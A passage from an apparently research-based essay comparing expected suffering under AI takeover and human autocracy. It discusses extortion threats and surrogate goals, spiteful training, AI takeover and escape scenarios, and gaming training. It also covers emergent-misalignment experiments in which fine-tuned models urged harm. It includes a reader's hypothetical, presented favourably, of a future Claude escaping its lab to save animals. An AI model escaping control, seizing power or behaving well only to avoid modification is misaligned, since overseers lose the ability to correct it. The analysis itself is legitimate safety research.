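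One reply is that reflection would correct the neglect, since CEV already includes concern for animals if people would have it on reflection. Stuart Russell has argued that human preferences already include some concern for animals, and that it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares about animals more than humans do. Moret answers that we wouldn't let an AI extrapolate only men's wishes on the assumption that men would come to care equally about women. He only needs to show a real chance of neglect, because the number of victims could be so large. The argument is fairly strong on those terms, but it leaves the size of that chance unknown.

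An autocrat might not reflect at all. For people outside his circle, his rule is much riskier than rule by everyone. For animals and digital minds the difference may be smaller, since most people neglect them too. One person's views can also be further from the average in either direction, and an autocrat who cared about animals could close every factory farm without persuading voters.

How a ruler treats people is a poor guide to how he would treat animals. According to *What is malevolence?*, Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons and described animal slaughter to his colleagues at dinner to put them off meat.

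The welfare of digital minds would depend partly on what the ruler wanted them for. The servants he met every day would probably be content, because most people prefer cheerful company. Those he never saw, such as the workers who ran his factories or the small processes inside his software, would have no such protection. Farm animals are in a similar position, because customers see the meat in the shop but not the farm.

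A ruler who loved nature might fill other planets with wildlife, and Moret thinks it plausible that suffering is very common in wild animals' lives and may even predominate. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft could have the same effect by accident, after many years of evolution. A ruler who loved history might want to watch a detailed simulation of the Roman Empire. If the simulated people could feel, the slaves and everyone killed in the arenas would suffer. An AI might run a few such simulations for research and then stop, but a ruler who enjoyed them could keep wanting new ones forever.

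### Empathy and the wish for admiration

Most people are reluctant to hurt others, partly because of empathy and partly because of norms, laws and fear of consequences. Absolute power would remove the laws and the consequences. A ruler's empathy could survive, since it doesn't depend on anyone else's power, but a ruler who never had much empathy would have nothing to replace those restraints.

Empathy is also weaker at a distance. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that the crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably couldn't have killed its people by hand. An autocrat would give his orders to an AI and might never see the results. Digital victims might not even have a face or a voice unless he asked for one. So empathy would protect the people around him more than the digital beings who might make up almost all of his realm's population.

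The wish for admiration might help in a different way. Althaus and Baumann note that most dictators have spent enormous resources on personality cults, and that many have portrayed themselves as selfless servants of the greater good. Someone who wants to seem kind has a reason to act kindly in public. But an autocrat would control what people saw, and he could create AIs that sincerely admired him whatever he did. Even honest admirers would protect only the beings they cared about, so if they thought of digital workers as tools, he would lose no admiration by mistreating them.

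This restraint might last longer in a small ruling group, because its members could want one another's respect and be unable to redesign one another. If one of them cared about digital minds, the others might agree to some protection to keep the peace. But in a group of fanatics, the same wish for respect would push members to become more and more ruthless, because the most ruthless would look the most devoted.

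### What abundance would change

Rulers have often hurt people because it was useful. Torture can frighten opponents, and forced labour is cheap. An autocrat whose AI controlled the world would have no opponents to fear and more wealth than he could use, so these reasons would largely disappear.

Abundance would also make it easier for a human ruler to avoid causing suffering. An indifferent AI would choose workers that suffer if they were even slightly cheaper. A ruler who already owned several galaxies would hardly notice spending 1% more on workers that can't suffer, so even slight compassion could be enough to make him choose them. This is probably the best reason to expect less incidental suffering under a human ruler than under an AI with random goals.

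A human ruler would spare his workers from suffering only if he knew about it and cared a little. Many people in rich countries could easily afford to stop buying factory-farmed meat, but they like the taste, are used to it and seldom see the farms. An autocrat might keep his suffering workers for equally trivial reasons. His wants could also grow with his wealth, for example if he used each new galaxy to run more simulations.

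Conflict might not disappear either. In an online discussion of the essay on fanaticism, Althaus agreed that people could compete more for status as scarcity decreases. But he doubted that bitter politics in the United States was evidence of this, because the country is very unequal and has weak safety nets, so people may still feel insecure. He expects future disagreements to be less about practical matters such as jobs and more about what people ultimately value, where fanatics are least willing to compromise. A sole ruler would have no equals to compete with, but he could still believe that some people deserve to suffer.

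Abundance would do little to reduce suffering that the ruler wants for its own sake, since creating a hell takes resources and he would have plenty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the torture in Nazi camps, the Gulag and Khmer Rouge prisons often seemed to go beyond what deterrence or control required, which suggests that revenge was part of the motive. A ruler could still want revenge after he no longer had practical reasons for torture.

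In the example where one autocrat in 250 is sadistic, the expected suffering under autocracy is about 5 units, and 4 of them come from the sadist. If abundance removed 99% of the suffering under the other autocrats, the total would fall only to about 4. Abundance is therefore a strong reason to favour autocracy only for someone who thinks that neglect, rather than cruel rulers, accounts for most of the expected suffering.

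Trade might limit cruelty in a world with several powers. The essay suggests that malevolent people would be easier to "buy out" than fanatics, because their wishes are more selfish and opportunistic. Others could offer such a person something he wanted more than to hurt people. But an autocrat who ruled the whole world would already own everything others could offer.

### Moral learning with AI advice

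A ruler could also ask his AI for moral advice. It might explain which of his digital workers can suffer, show him what their lives are like and point out where his beliefs contradict each other. Whether he would listen depends on why he was causing suffering.

Advice would probably help most with an indifferent ruler. He may neglect digital minds because he has never thought about them or mistakenly believes they can't feel. Correcting that mistake wouldn't threaten anything he values, and if painless workers were cheap, he might tell the AI to use them. But he would have to ask about digital minds, or the AI would have to raise the subject, and an AI trained to please him might avoid bad news. Moret's concern also remains, since the ruler could learn all the facts about animals and digital minds and still not care very much.

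A malevolent ruler may or may not want to become less malevolent. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which people with strong dark traits disliked those traits less than other people did, but still rated them below the midpoint of the scale. An autocrat who was ashamed of his sadism could use AI to get rid of it, which nobody can reliably do today. But other malevolent people are comfortable with the way they are. Malignant narcissism, for example, by definition includes sadism that the person accepts as part of himself.

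Fanatical rulers are the least likely to learn that they are wrong. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocracy in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands and then obtains a superintelligent AI. To change his mind, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI acting in his interests might try to spare him that realization. Asking what he would want if he were more like the person he wishes to be might not help, because he may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt.

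The writers may be too pessimistic about some fanatics. They say that many could eventually reform, and an immortal ruler would have a very long time to change. If he had a 1% chance of giving up his cruellest beliefs each century, he would be more likely than not to do so within 7,000 years, which is short compared with the future he might rule. But a ruler who is certain he is right has good reason to guard against this, and he could order his AI to ignore him if he later began to doubt.

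## Threats and conflict between powerful agents

A ruler may also cause suffering to gain leverage over someone who wants to prevent it. For example, a rival could tell an autocrat to hand over a tenth of his territory, or it will torture a billion simulated people. The rival doesn't need to enjoy torture to make this threat, because it can use the autocrat's compassion to gain territory. Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that threats against altruistic values, whether from powerful AI agents or from humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It doesn't compare the two in this judgement.

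### Why suffering gives leverage

A threat works only if the target cares about the outcome and believes the threatener might bring it about. An AI that wants only paperclips doesn't care if someone tortures simulated people, so a rival gains nothing by threatening to torture them. The rival would threaten the AI's factories instead. A war over factories could still hurt sentient workers, but only as a side effect.

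An indifferent AI has little reason to make anyone suffer on purpose unless threats are involved. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter made this point about the Center on Long-Term Risk's work, writing that it would be surprising if an amoral AI found it more useful for humans to suffer than not to exist, and that conflict is the most plausible exception. After another reader brought up nature simulations, the reviewer limited the claim to the largest s-risks, in which someone deliberately produces suffering on a wide scale.

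### How a threat ends in suffering

In this example with invented numbers, A and B each rule a region of space. A cares about suffering and B doesn't. B demands resources worth 4 units to each of them and threatens to run simulations full of suffering if A refuses. A would count those simulations as a loss of 10 units. Running them would use 1 unit of B's computing power.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
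| B makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B makes the threat and A gives in | −4 | 4 |
| A refuses and B backs down | 0 | 0 |
| A refuses and B carries out the threat | −10 | −1 |

Once A has refused, B does better by backing down, because B would lose 1 unit by running the simulations and gain nothing. If A knows this, A can safely refuse. B can solve this by committing in advance, for instance by building a machine that will run the simulations automatically if A refuses. A would then rather give in and lose 4 units than refuse and lose 10. But A can commit too, and if B knows that A has committed never to give in, B can only lose by making the threat.

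If each side knows what the other will do, nobody suffers, because either A gives in or B never makes the threat. Suffering can occur when they misjudge each other. Suppose B has built the machine, but A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is bluffing. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, which is less than the 4 units A would lose by giving in. B, meanwhile, thinks A has only a 30% chance of refusing, so the threat has an expected gain of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 units. B makes the threat, A refuses, and the machine runs the simulations. Both end up worse off than if A had given in, although each made the best choice given its beliefs.

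The same outcome is possible if both sides commit before learning what the other has done. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first, but they crash if both do it at once.

If A cared less about suffering, B might threaten to create more of it. If A cared half as much, B could threaten twice as much suffering, giving up 2 units, and still expect to gain 2.2. If A cared only a tenth as much, B would have to threaten ten times as much suffering to have the same effect, and giving up 10 units would make the threat no longer worthwhile. A mildly compassionate ruler could therefore face larger threats than a very compassionate one, while a nearly indifferent ruler would face none.

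### Which ruler is more exposed

Almost any human ruler cares about some beings who can suffer, so a rival could pressure him by threatening to hurt them. A benign autocrat who wants to protect every digital mind would cause the least suffering through neglect, but he would also give a rival the most leverage. Even a selfish autocrat would fear for himself and perhaps for copies of his own mind, and a fanatic might care about his fellow believers. An AI with random goals would be a poor target for such threats, but an AI that had picked up some concern for people from human text could be as vulnerable to them as a human.

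An AI that is hard to threaten could still threaten others. It would have no moral reluctance to do so and would consider only what it might gain or lose. A human ruler might be reluctant, but Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people are less opposed than others to making threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. They cite research linking dark traits to threats of punishment at work, which is weak evidence about how someone would behave as ruler of the world. They also worry that AI systems could inherit malevolent people's willingness to make threats and carry them out.

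Suppose each ruler, AI or human, has a 10% chance of meeting a rival of similar power, and half of all rivals care about suffering. Each side threatens a caring opponent with suffering half the time, and one threat in ten is carried out, creating 1,000 units of suffering. The AI is indifferent to suffering, so only a caring rival is a possible target, and the expected suffering under AI takeover is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2.5 units. Under a human ruler who cares about suffering, it is 7.5 units, of which 5 come from threats against him and 2.5 from threats he makes. Even if he never threatened anyone, the total would be twice as high as under the AI.

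### During the takeover and long afterwards

Threats could play a part in the takeover itself, when governments, companies and AI systems might all be competing for control. Many of the people who resist will care about others, so both a human and an AI attempting a takeover would have someone to threaten. But the contestants would control only a small part of the resources that the winner will eventually have. The suffering they could cause then would be terrible for the victims but small compared with what could happen over a very long future.

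However, some threats could still be carried out after the contest ends. A contestant might commit its AI to punish everyone who resisted, and if that contestant won, the AI could use the resources of a galaxy to do so. A winner who wasn't bound by the commitment would gain little from keeping it, since nobody would be left to deter. An AI that cared only about paperclips would therefore probably drop the punishment, but a vengeful person might not.

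A ruler might also meet another civilisation millions of years later, though this is much more speculative because nobody knows whether there are any within reach. Such a civilisation could threaten far more suffering than anyone on Earth could during a takeover. Distance would offer little protection, because the civilisation could run the simulations on its own computers. Distance would also make mistakes more likely. If messages took thousands of years to arrive, each side would be acting on very old information about what the other wanted and had committed to.

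### Whether humans would make more mistakes

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to mishandle commitments and threats. He expects an AI that seized power to be extremely smart and to avoid such costly errors, and he calls this "a very big deal". But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do just as well. This greatly weakens the argument here, because a human autocrat has powerful, obedient AI that could advise him or negotiate for him.

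The difference then depends on whether the autocrat listens to advice. He might reject a good deal because it felt humiliating, or issue an ultimatum in anger before asking for advice. An AI could also make mistakes early on. It might take over as soon as it could, having already made commitments it would later regard as foolish.

Good judgement wouldn't always prevent conflict either. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, argue that the best bargaining strategy can involve a calculated risk of war, even if the two sides can write and enforce any contract. If the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. In the example with A and B, neither side reasoned badly. Greater intelligence might have helped them judge each other more accurately, but B would have made the threat whenever the chance of refusal was below 80%.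 Davidson's point is a good reason to worry about a ruler who ignores his advisers, but a fairly weak reason to favour AI takeover in general.

### Spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as a preference for frustrating other people's preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent might accept a loss to harm someone even if it gained nothing else. They argue that spite can make conflict worse because the agent minds its own losses less if its opponent also loses, and finds winning more rewarding since the opponent ends up with less.

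Suppose B values each unit that A loses at 0.2 units. Carrying out the threat now gives B −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1 unit, so B would rather do it than back down and no longer needs a machine to make the threat believable. But B would also gain by running the simulations after A had paid, so A would have no reason to pay. If B felt spite only towards those who refused, A could avoid the suffering by paying, which could make B better at extortion than if B felt spite towards everyone.

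People may have evolved a desire for revenge because others are less likely to cheat someone known to retaliate whatever the consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI training could select for a desire to harm others in a similar way. For example, an AI rewarded for beating its opponents might learn to value their losses as well as its own gains. An AI trained on human text could also imitate vengeful people. The Center cites the behaviour of Bing's chatbot in 2023 as an example.

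A human ruler would be more likely to be spiteful from the start, whereas an AI would have to acquire spite in training. Developers could try to prevent that, but other AIs might offer their AI worse deals if they thought it was less spiteful. According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

### Giving threats a harmless target

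An agent could protect what it cares about by giving a threatener something else to target. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named the idea a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears being killed, makes herself care just as strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. She may still give him money, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless platinum sphere and she survives.

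In the example with A and B, A could come to object to the sphere as much as to the simulations. If B also lost 1 unit by making the sphere, B would have as much leverage as before. A might still lose 4 units by giving in, but refusing would no longer lead to any suffering.

For this to work, B has to believe that A really cares about the sphere. Threatening to make the sphere must also be about as attractive to B as the original threat. If making it is harder than carrying out the original threat, B may go back to threatening torture, and if it is easier, A may receive more threats. B could also make both threats at once to put more pressure on A. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that B can raise the stakes by making a bigger one. Another obstacle is that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is, as Baumann discusses in *Challenges to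 implementing surrogate goals*.

Baumann thinks people would find it hard to adopt surrogate goals, though he suggests that outrage at flag burning may work a little like one. An autocrat could instead give a surrogate goal to the AI that negotiates for him, but a rival might then try to threaten him directly. A misaligned AI could change its own goals more easily than a person could. But if it didn't care about suffering, a surrogate goal would protect only what it did value, such as paperclips. To reduce suffering from the AI's threats, the people or civilisations it threatened would need surrogate goals too.

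*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with language models in which the harmless alternative was burning money. For example, a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business became a threat to burn $100. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with both kinds of threat and tested whether a model would respond to both in the same way.

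Simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired responses, worked much better. So did splitting the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. When burning money came up without a threat, this method changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models.

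These results suggest that developers could give an AI a surrogate goal without changing much else about it. But the tests used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. The approach also depends on a threatener believing in the surrogate goal and switching to the harmless target, which the experiment didn't test.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off than their original strategies would have. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) investigated how far such changes can help agents who might otherwise fail to coordinate in games like Chicken. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied promises that others can check afterwards. For some cases, they found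 efficient ways to tell whether an improvement exists, but they showed that the problem is NP-hard in others, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

This work grew out of a broader research agenda on cooperation and conflict that Jesse Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The agenda covers how AIs could make believable commitments, which bargaining methods avoid destructive conflict, and what researchers can learn from current systems. Believable commitments are useful for both treaties and threats, so progress on them could help or harm. The Center now tests whether models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run these tests. The work is still at an early stage, and the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that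 a shortage of researchers is holding it back.

### One ruler or several

A threat requires at least two agents with power of their own. A human or AI ruler who controlled everything within reach would have nobody to extort or fear, so the comparison between AI takeover and human autocracy would depend only on neglect and cruelty. According to a summary of Clifton's agenda on the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement, widely shared power seems more dangerous at first glance, but research on international relations complicates that view.

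Either kind of takeover could leave several rulers in power. Members of a human ruling group could threaten one another's families, followers or digital copies. Several AIs with random goals would have less reason to threaten one another with suffering, but if even one of them cared about suffering, the others could use such threats against it.

Even an autocrat with no rivals might create some by settling distant galaxies. If he sent copies of himself to govern them, each copy might want power for itself. Copies of a paperclip maximiser would share the goal of making more paperclips, regardless of which copy made them. An autocrat could get a similar result by putting AIs with identical instructions in charge of his colonies, but he would have to trust those AIs more than copies of himself.

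## What a successful takeover suggests about the ruler's values

Most people would never try to take over the world, and most AI systems may not either. To compare the two futures, we have to compare the people and AIs that would try and succeed, which could be very different from the average. A generally kind population can still end up with cruel rulers if cruelty helps people gain power. Similarly, an AI that takes over may be much worse than most, since its developers were presumably trying to build one that wouldn't take over.

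Davidson discusses this problem in his note on human and AI takeover, which Forethought published in January 2025 and updated that May. Forethought calls it a "rough research note" and warns that it is less confident in the note's methods and conclusions. Davidson mainly uses human moral standards, by which a ruler who wastes most of the universe causes a serious loss, whereas on a strict suffering-focused view that waste is harmless.

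### Why AIs might be kinder than people

Davidson expects future AIs to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and people still learn from experience that subtler kinds of selfishness benefit them. Society tries to discourage this, but it can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers can monitor a model's behaviour and even its reasoning, and they reward it for kindness far more often than evolution or society rewarded us. Davidson describes today's models as humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind.

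A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note looked for evidence in experiments where language models play simple economic games. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's model Claude is more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western person in such games, and that most other models are about the same or a bit worse. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In another, GPT-4 permanently stopped cooperating after an opponent defected once. These models are now several generations old. The commenter also pointed out that the models had nothing to gain or lose, and that people might be more generous too if no real money were involved.

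Another commenter expected AIs to behave much like humans under similar incentives, though companies might train them to behave better because a badly behaved model would damage the company's reputation. Someone replied that this difference is massive, since one model's behaviour reflects on millions of copies. But the reputational pressure would end with the takeover, because an AI that rules the world doesn't need to keep customers.

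Davidson's main worry about his own argument is that future training may contain much less kindness. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train models mostly on automated tasks such as games, programming and AI research, where the reward depends only on success. This could teach a model to use resources efficiently, track its progress minute by minute and avoid anything the task doesn't require. Davidson fears that an AI with these drives would waste large parts of the future, though he thinks it would still care somewhat about being helpful and harmless. If outcomes are ranked by suffering, avoiding unnecessary effort is more worrying than the waste, because tasks rarely require checking whether a worker is in pain.

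He also expects how much kindness training an AI gets to depend on its job. Models that work as counsellors or teachers may get a lot, while models that do research or logistics may get only a little. An AI that does research on other AIs seems better placed to take over than one that comforts patients, so the AIs with the best opportunities may be among the least kind.

### Failed obedience and failed values

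Even if AIs are kinder than people on average, the ones that seize power could be worse than the people who do. Davidson explains this with two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values. We know roughly how much human values vary, but an AI's values could be almost anything, so the AI curve should be much wider.

Suppose values are scored on a scale where higher is kinder. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those who score below −2 would seize power. The people who seize power then average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. Although AIs are kinder on average, their scores vary more, so a larger share of them fall far below the cutoff.

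Davidson then says that a single cutoff isn't quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law, other people's property and their freedom, and only partly on what they want in the long run. Someone with admirable goals might take over to achieve them. So an AI takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values. Some researchers think obedience is unnatural for a capable planner in a way that good values might not be. If they're right, developers could easily fail to make an AI obedient but still give it good values.

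One of Davidson's readers on LessWrong imagined a future version of Claude that escapes from its lab to save the animals. The reader thought humanity would be better off with that AI than with a typical power-hungry person who had an obedient superintelligence. If the AI also cared about digital minds, someone with a suffering-focused view might prefer it to almost any human ruler.

The distinction between disobedience and bad values is less reassuring if the two tend to occur together. Suppose developers could end up with any of 1,000 equally likely AIs, of which 800 have good values and 900 are obedient, and only the 100 disobedient ones might take over. If obedience and values are unrelated, 80 of those 100 have good values. If whatever ruins obedience often ruins values too, it might be only 40. And if good values also make an AI reluctant to seize power, so that those 40 are only a quarter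 as likely to do it as the other 60, about 14% of AI takeovers would produce a ruler with good values. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, though the first seems optimistic because developers use much the same training to instill obedience and good values.

Bad values also needn't be cruel. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes two kinds of misalignment that could lead an AI to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it may give that harm considerable weight but disempower them anyway because it values some other goal much more. The second kind seems much less dangerous for digital workers, because if sparing them barely hindered that goal, the AI would have little reason to override its concern for others.

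Several commenters thought Davidson was too optimistic about an AI's values in the first place. One argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward and keeps its developers from changing it. Training would then reward a paperclip maximiser as much as a kind AI. This commenter already expects a capable AI's goals to be more or less random, so learning that it had taken over would hardly change that expectation. Davidson's optimism relies heavily on how today's models behave, which on this view is weak evidence of the goals of a much more capable AI.

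The commenter evhub thought Davidson would be right only if alignment turns out to be easy. evhub thought it would probably be easy enough if developers kept training mainly on human text, with a little training on human preferences. But evhub expected them to use much more reinforcement learning based on results, as OpenAI had done with its reasoning model o1. That would make a takeover more likely, and the AI's values worse if one happened.

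Commenters also disagreed about how strange an AI's goals would be. Davidson expects people to recognise these goals, because humans and AIs both learn to divide the world into the same natural concepts. One critic replied that neural networks often learn goals quite different from what their trainers wanted. Another reader pointed out that such goals could still be easy to express in human terms. The critic accepted this and mentioned a network that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Researchers could work out and describe that goal, but the critic expected this to become harder as systems grow more complex, and admitted having no strong evidence for that.

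Davidson sees recognisable goals as good news, but they could be bad from the view of someone who wants above all to prevent suffering, because an AI whose goals involve people is more likely to be a near miss than one whose goals no human would understand. The same concern applies to a commenter's suggestion that AIs will keep more human values in worlds where alignment only just failed.

### How selection changes the odds for a human ruler

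A successful takeover is evidence that a human ruler has worse values, too. Davidson thinks the person who seizes power for a small group may well be self-obsessed and have dark traits, and that this selection effect could be very strong.

Suppose 1% of the people with a chance of seizing power are malevolent, and that they are 20 times as likely as the others to do it. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are malevolent. Their combined chance of success is the same as that of 2,000 ordinary candidates, and there are 9,900 ordinary candidates. The malevolent share of those who succeed is therefore 2,000 ÷ 11,900, or about 17%. In general, if a share p of candidates has some trait, and the trait makes success r times as likely, the share among those who succeed is

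rp / (rp + 1 − p)

If malevolent candidates were only 5 times as likely to succeed, their share would be about 5%. If they were 100 times as likely, it would be about half.

The same calculation applies to much rarer traits. In an earlier example, autocracy and AI takeover had equal expected suffering if about one autocrat in 250 was an extreme sadist. With a 20-fold advantage, extreme sadists would need to make up only about one in 5,000 candidates to reach that share. But wanting power and being willing to lie for it help someone seize it, while enjoying torture may not. If it doesn't, sadists would be more common among rulers than among candidates only to the extent that they also tend to have the useful traits.

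*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay from spring 2026, challenges the idea that power selects strongly for evil. It considers what Putin would do with the future if he no longer had to defend his position and could become wiser and learn any fact. This applies coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to a single person, and it's a more favourable case than an autocrat who never reflects. The essay's guess is that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, and it argues that most of the selection for powerful positions must be for competence. People also tend to exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are. A lot of what looks like evil may just be what a dictator has to do to stay in power, such as crushing rivals and paying off cronies.

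This argument is compatible with the 17% figure. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 halvings of the pool, and a 20-fold advantage for malevolent people accounts for only about four of those halvings. Competence, luck and connections could therefore explain most of the selection, and the share of malevolent rulers could still rise from 1% to 17%. The advantage would have to be only about threefold for that share to be 3%.

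The essay's writer also thinks that people in very competitive positions need largely intact minds to do their jobs, which would rule out many of the worst fanatics. The historical dictators discussed earlier make this hard to accept as a general rule. It might also be less true of an AI-assisted takeover, because an obedient AI could do much of the planning and persuading that a dictator once had to be good at.

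One commenter on the essay thought that powerful people are selected for callousness first, and that many get a pleasure from terrorising others that admiration can't replace. Another recognised this in acquaintances who had won scholarships for "leadership potential" and liked to boast about crushing people. The writer replied that a ruler might well want some people to terrorise but probably wouldn't want vastly more of them just because he had more space. The first commenter answered that a selfish ruler might not want a vast flourishing civilisation either. He might leave most of the universe unused and keep a small population that lived and died at his whim.

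A ruler like that would score very badly on the total view, and the commenter preferred extinction to the risk of Putin getting such an AI. On the strict suffering-focused view, however, the ruler's small population might suffer less in total than the workers of an indifferent AI that had settled several galaxies. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether he would want more victims as his resources grew.

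A similar disagreement came up in the replies to Davidson. One commenter suggested that most of the universe would be quite good under a human ruler, with bad conditions only near the dictator, because few power-seekers care what happens in other galaxies. A critic pointed out that many people have strong and sometimes ugly views about how everyone should live, and asked why someone obsessed with power would leave distant galaxies to other people when he could turn them into stores of energy to prolong his own life. But a galaxy used that way might contain very little suffering.

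### How the route to power affects who rules

Who could seize power also depends on how well AI companies protect their models' weights. Another of Davidson's readers considered a case where the companies use their models carefully but fail to prevent theft of the weights. The thieves would have to be willing and able to break into a large company or the US government, and the reader expected a typical takeover by them to be worse than a typical AI takeover. If the weights were secure, the people with access would be better on average, but an AI that took over would still have to be willing to scheme against humans.

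In the formula, theft could increase both p and r. Criminals and secret services might include more malevolent people than the staff of an AI company, and stealing a model to rule the world takes more ruthlessness than being in charge when it becomes powerful. A company's head could seize power with very little effort if its AI obeyed only him. We would learn less about his character from such a takeover than from a violent one, because a fairly ordinary person might also give in to the temptation.

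### Rulers who no longer need anyone

A common reply to Davidson was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. One commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while many of the goals an AI might have would lead to extinction.

Someone else objected that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while committing genocide, but he needed those people. If he could have replaced anyone he liked with an AI, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first commenter answered that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, whether the desire is to be loved or to make everyone cower in fear, and that simulations wouldn't satisfy them. The objector expected AIs to be better company than people on almost every measure, including humour and courage, and saw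 nothing unreal about a silicon mind.

A ranking by suffering depends less on whether the autocrat keeps humans alive than on how he treats any minds that replace them. He has some reason to make them happy if he wants companions, but if he wants minds that cower, he needs them to be afraid, and simulated people would be as useful to him as humans if their fear were real. One commenter thought that extinction by AI could be better than rule by a person willing to impose severe suffering. This is close to the suffering-focused view, provided that the AI didn't cause as much suffering afterwards.

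### Whether AIs lack cruel motives

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do evil things out of sadism or revenge, and he mentions s-risks when making this point. An AI with alien values wouldn't have these motives, and developers will try to avoid rewarding them. A LessWrong commenter listed many other reasons people hurt each other, including envy, religious dogma, sexual desire and the belief that suffering gives life meaning. But making humans suffer wouldn't help an AI achieve most goals.

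Davidson gives this point only a few lines, but it may be the strongest part of his case on a suffering-focused view, because rare cruel rulers can account for most of the expected suffering under autocracy. After weighing it with the other considerations, he says he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". The commenter who recalled being at the Center on Long-Term Risk during earlier discussions considered the same arguments and thought human takeover would be better in expectation, with significant uncertainty.

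Since 2025, experiments have made it harder to assume that AIs will lack cruel motives. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment" and have since produced it in many other models by training them on bad advice or on seemingly harmless data, such as crude jokes about excrement or unusual tastes in art, and by rewarding them for exploiting loopholes in harmless tasks.

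One of several competing explanations is that a model learns about malicious characters from human text, and that narrow training strengthens a malicious persona it already contains. Another is that the model infers an intention from its examples, since someone who keeps supplying insecure code without a warning probably means harm. A third attributes the effect to properties of the training process itself. If the persona explanation is right, it undermines part of Davidson's argument, namely his expectation that alien values will be free of sadism. A model that learned from human writing also learned what sadists are like, even if nobody rewarded it for behaving like one.

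A high score for misalignment may have little to do with cruelty. Most studies use a second language model to rate the tested model's answers, then report a single percentage. Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 test items, eight models and thirteen sets of harmful training data. They found that models with similar overall scores could behave badly in very different ways. In earlier work they describe, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to give directly harmful recommendations. The eight categories include hostility to humans, abusive language, flattery and making things up, but none measures whether a model wants anyone to suffer.

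It can also be hard to tell malice from damage, because fine-tuning can make a model less capable or less likely to refuse requests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a finding that harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51% in one type of model. To check for such effects, Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no emergent misalignment, which suggests that the content of the harmful answers makes a difference.

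The effect is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, which suggests the training acts partly on existing tendencies. Retraining helps but may not fully remove the problem. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated their own misalignment close to zero before the harmful training, at an average of 0.53 after it, and at 0.19 after retraining.

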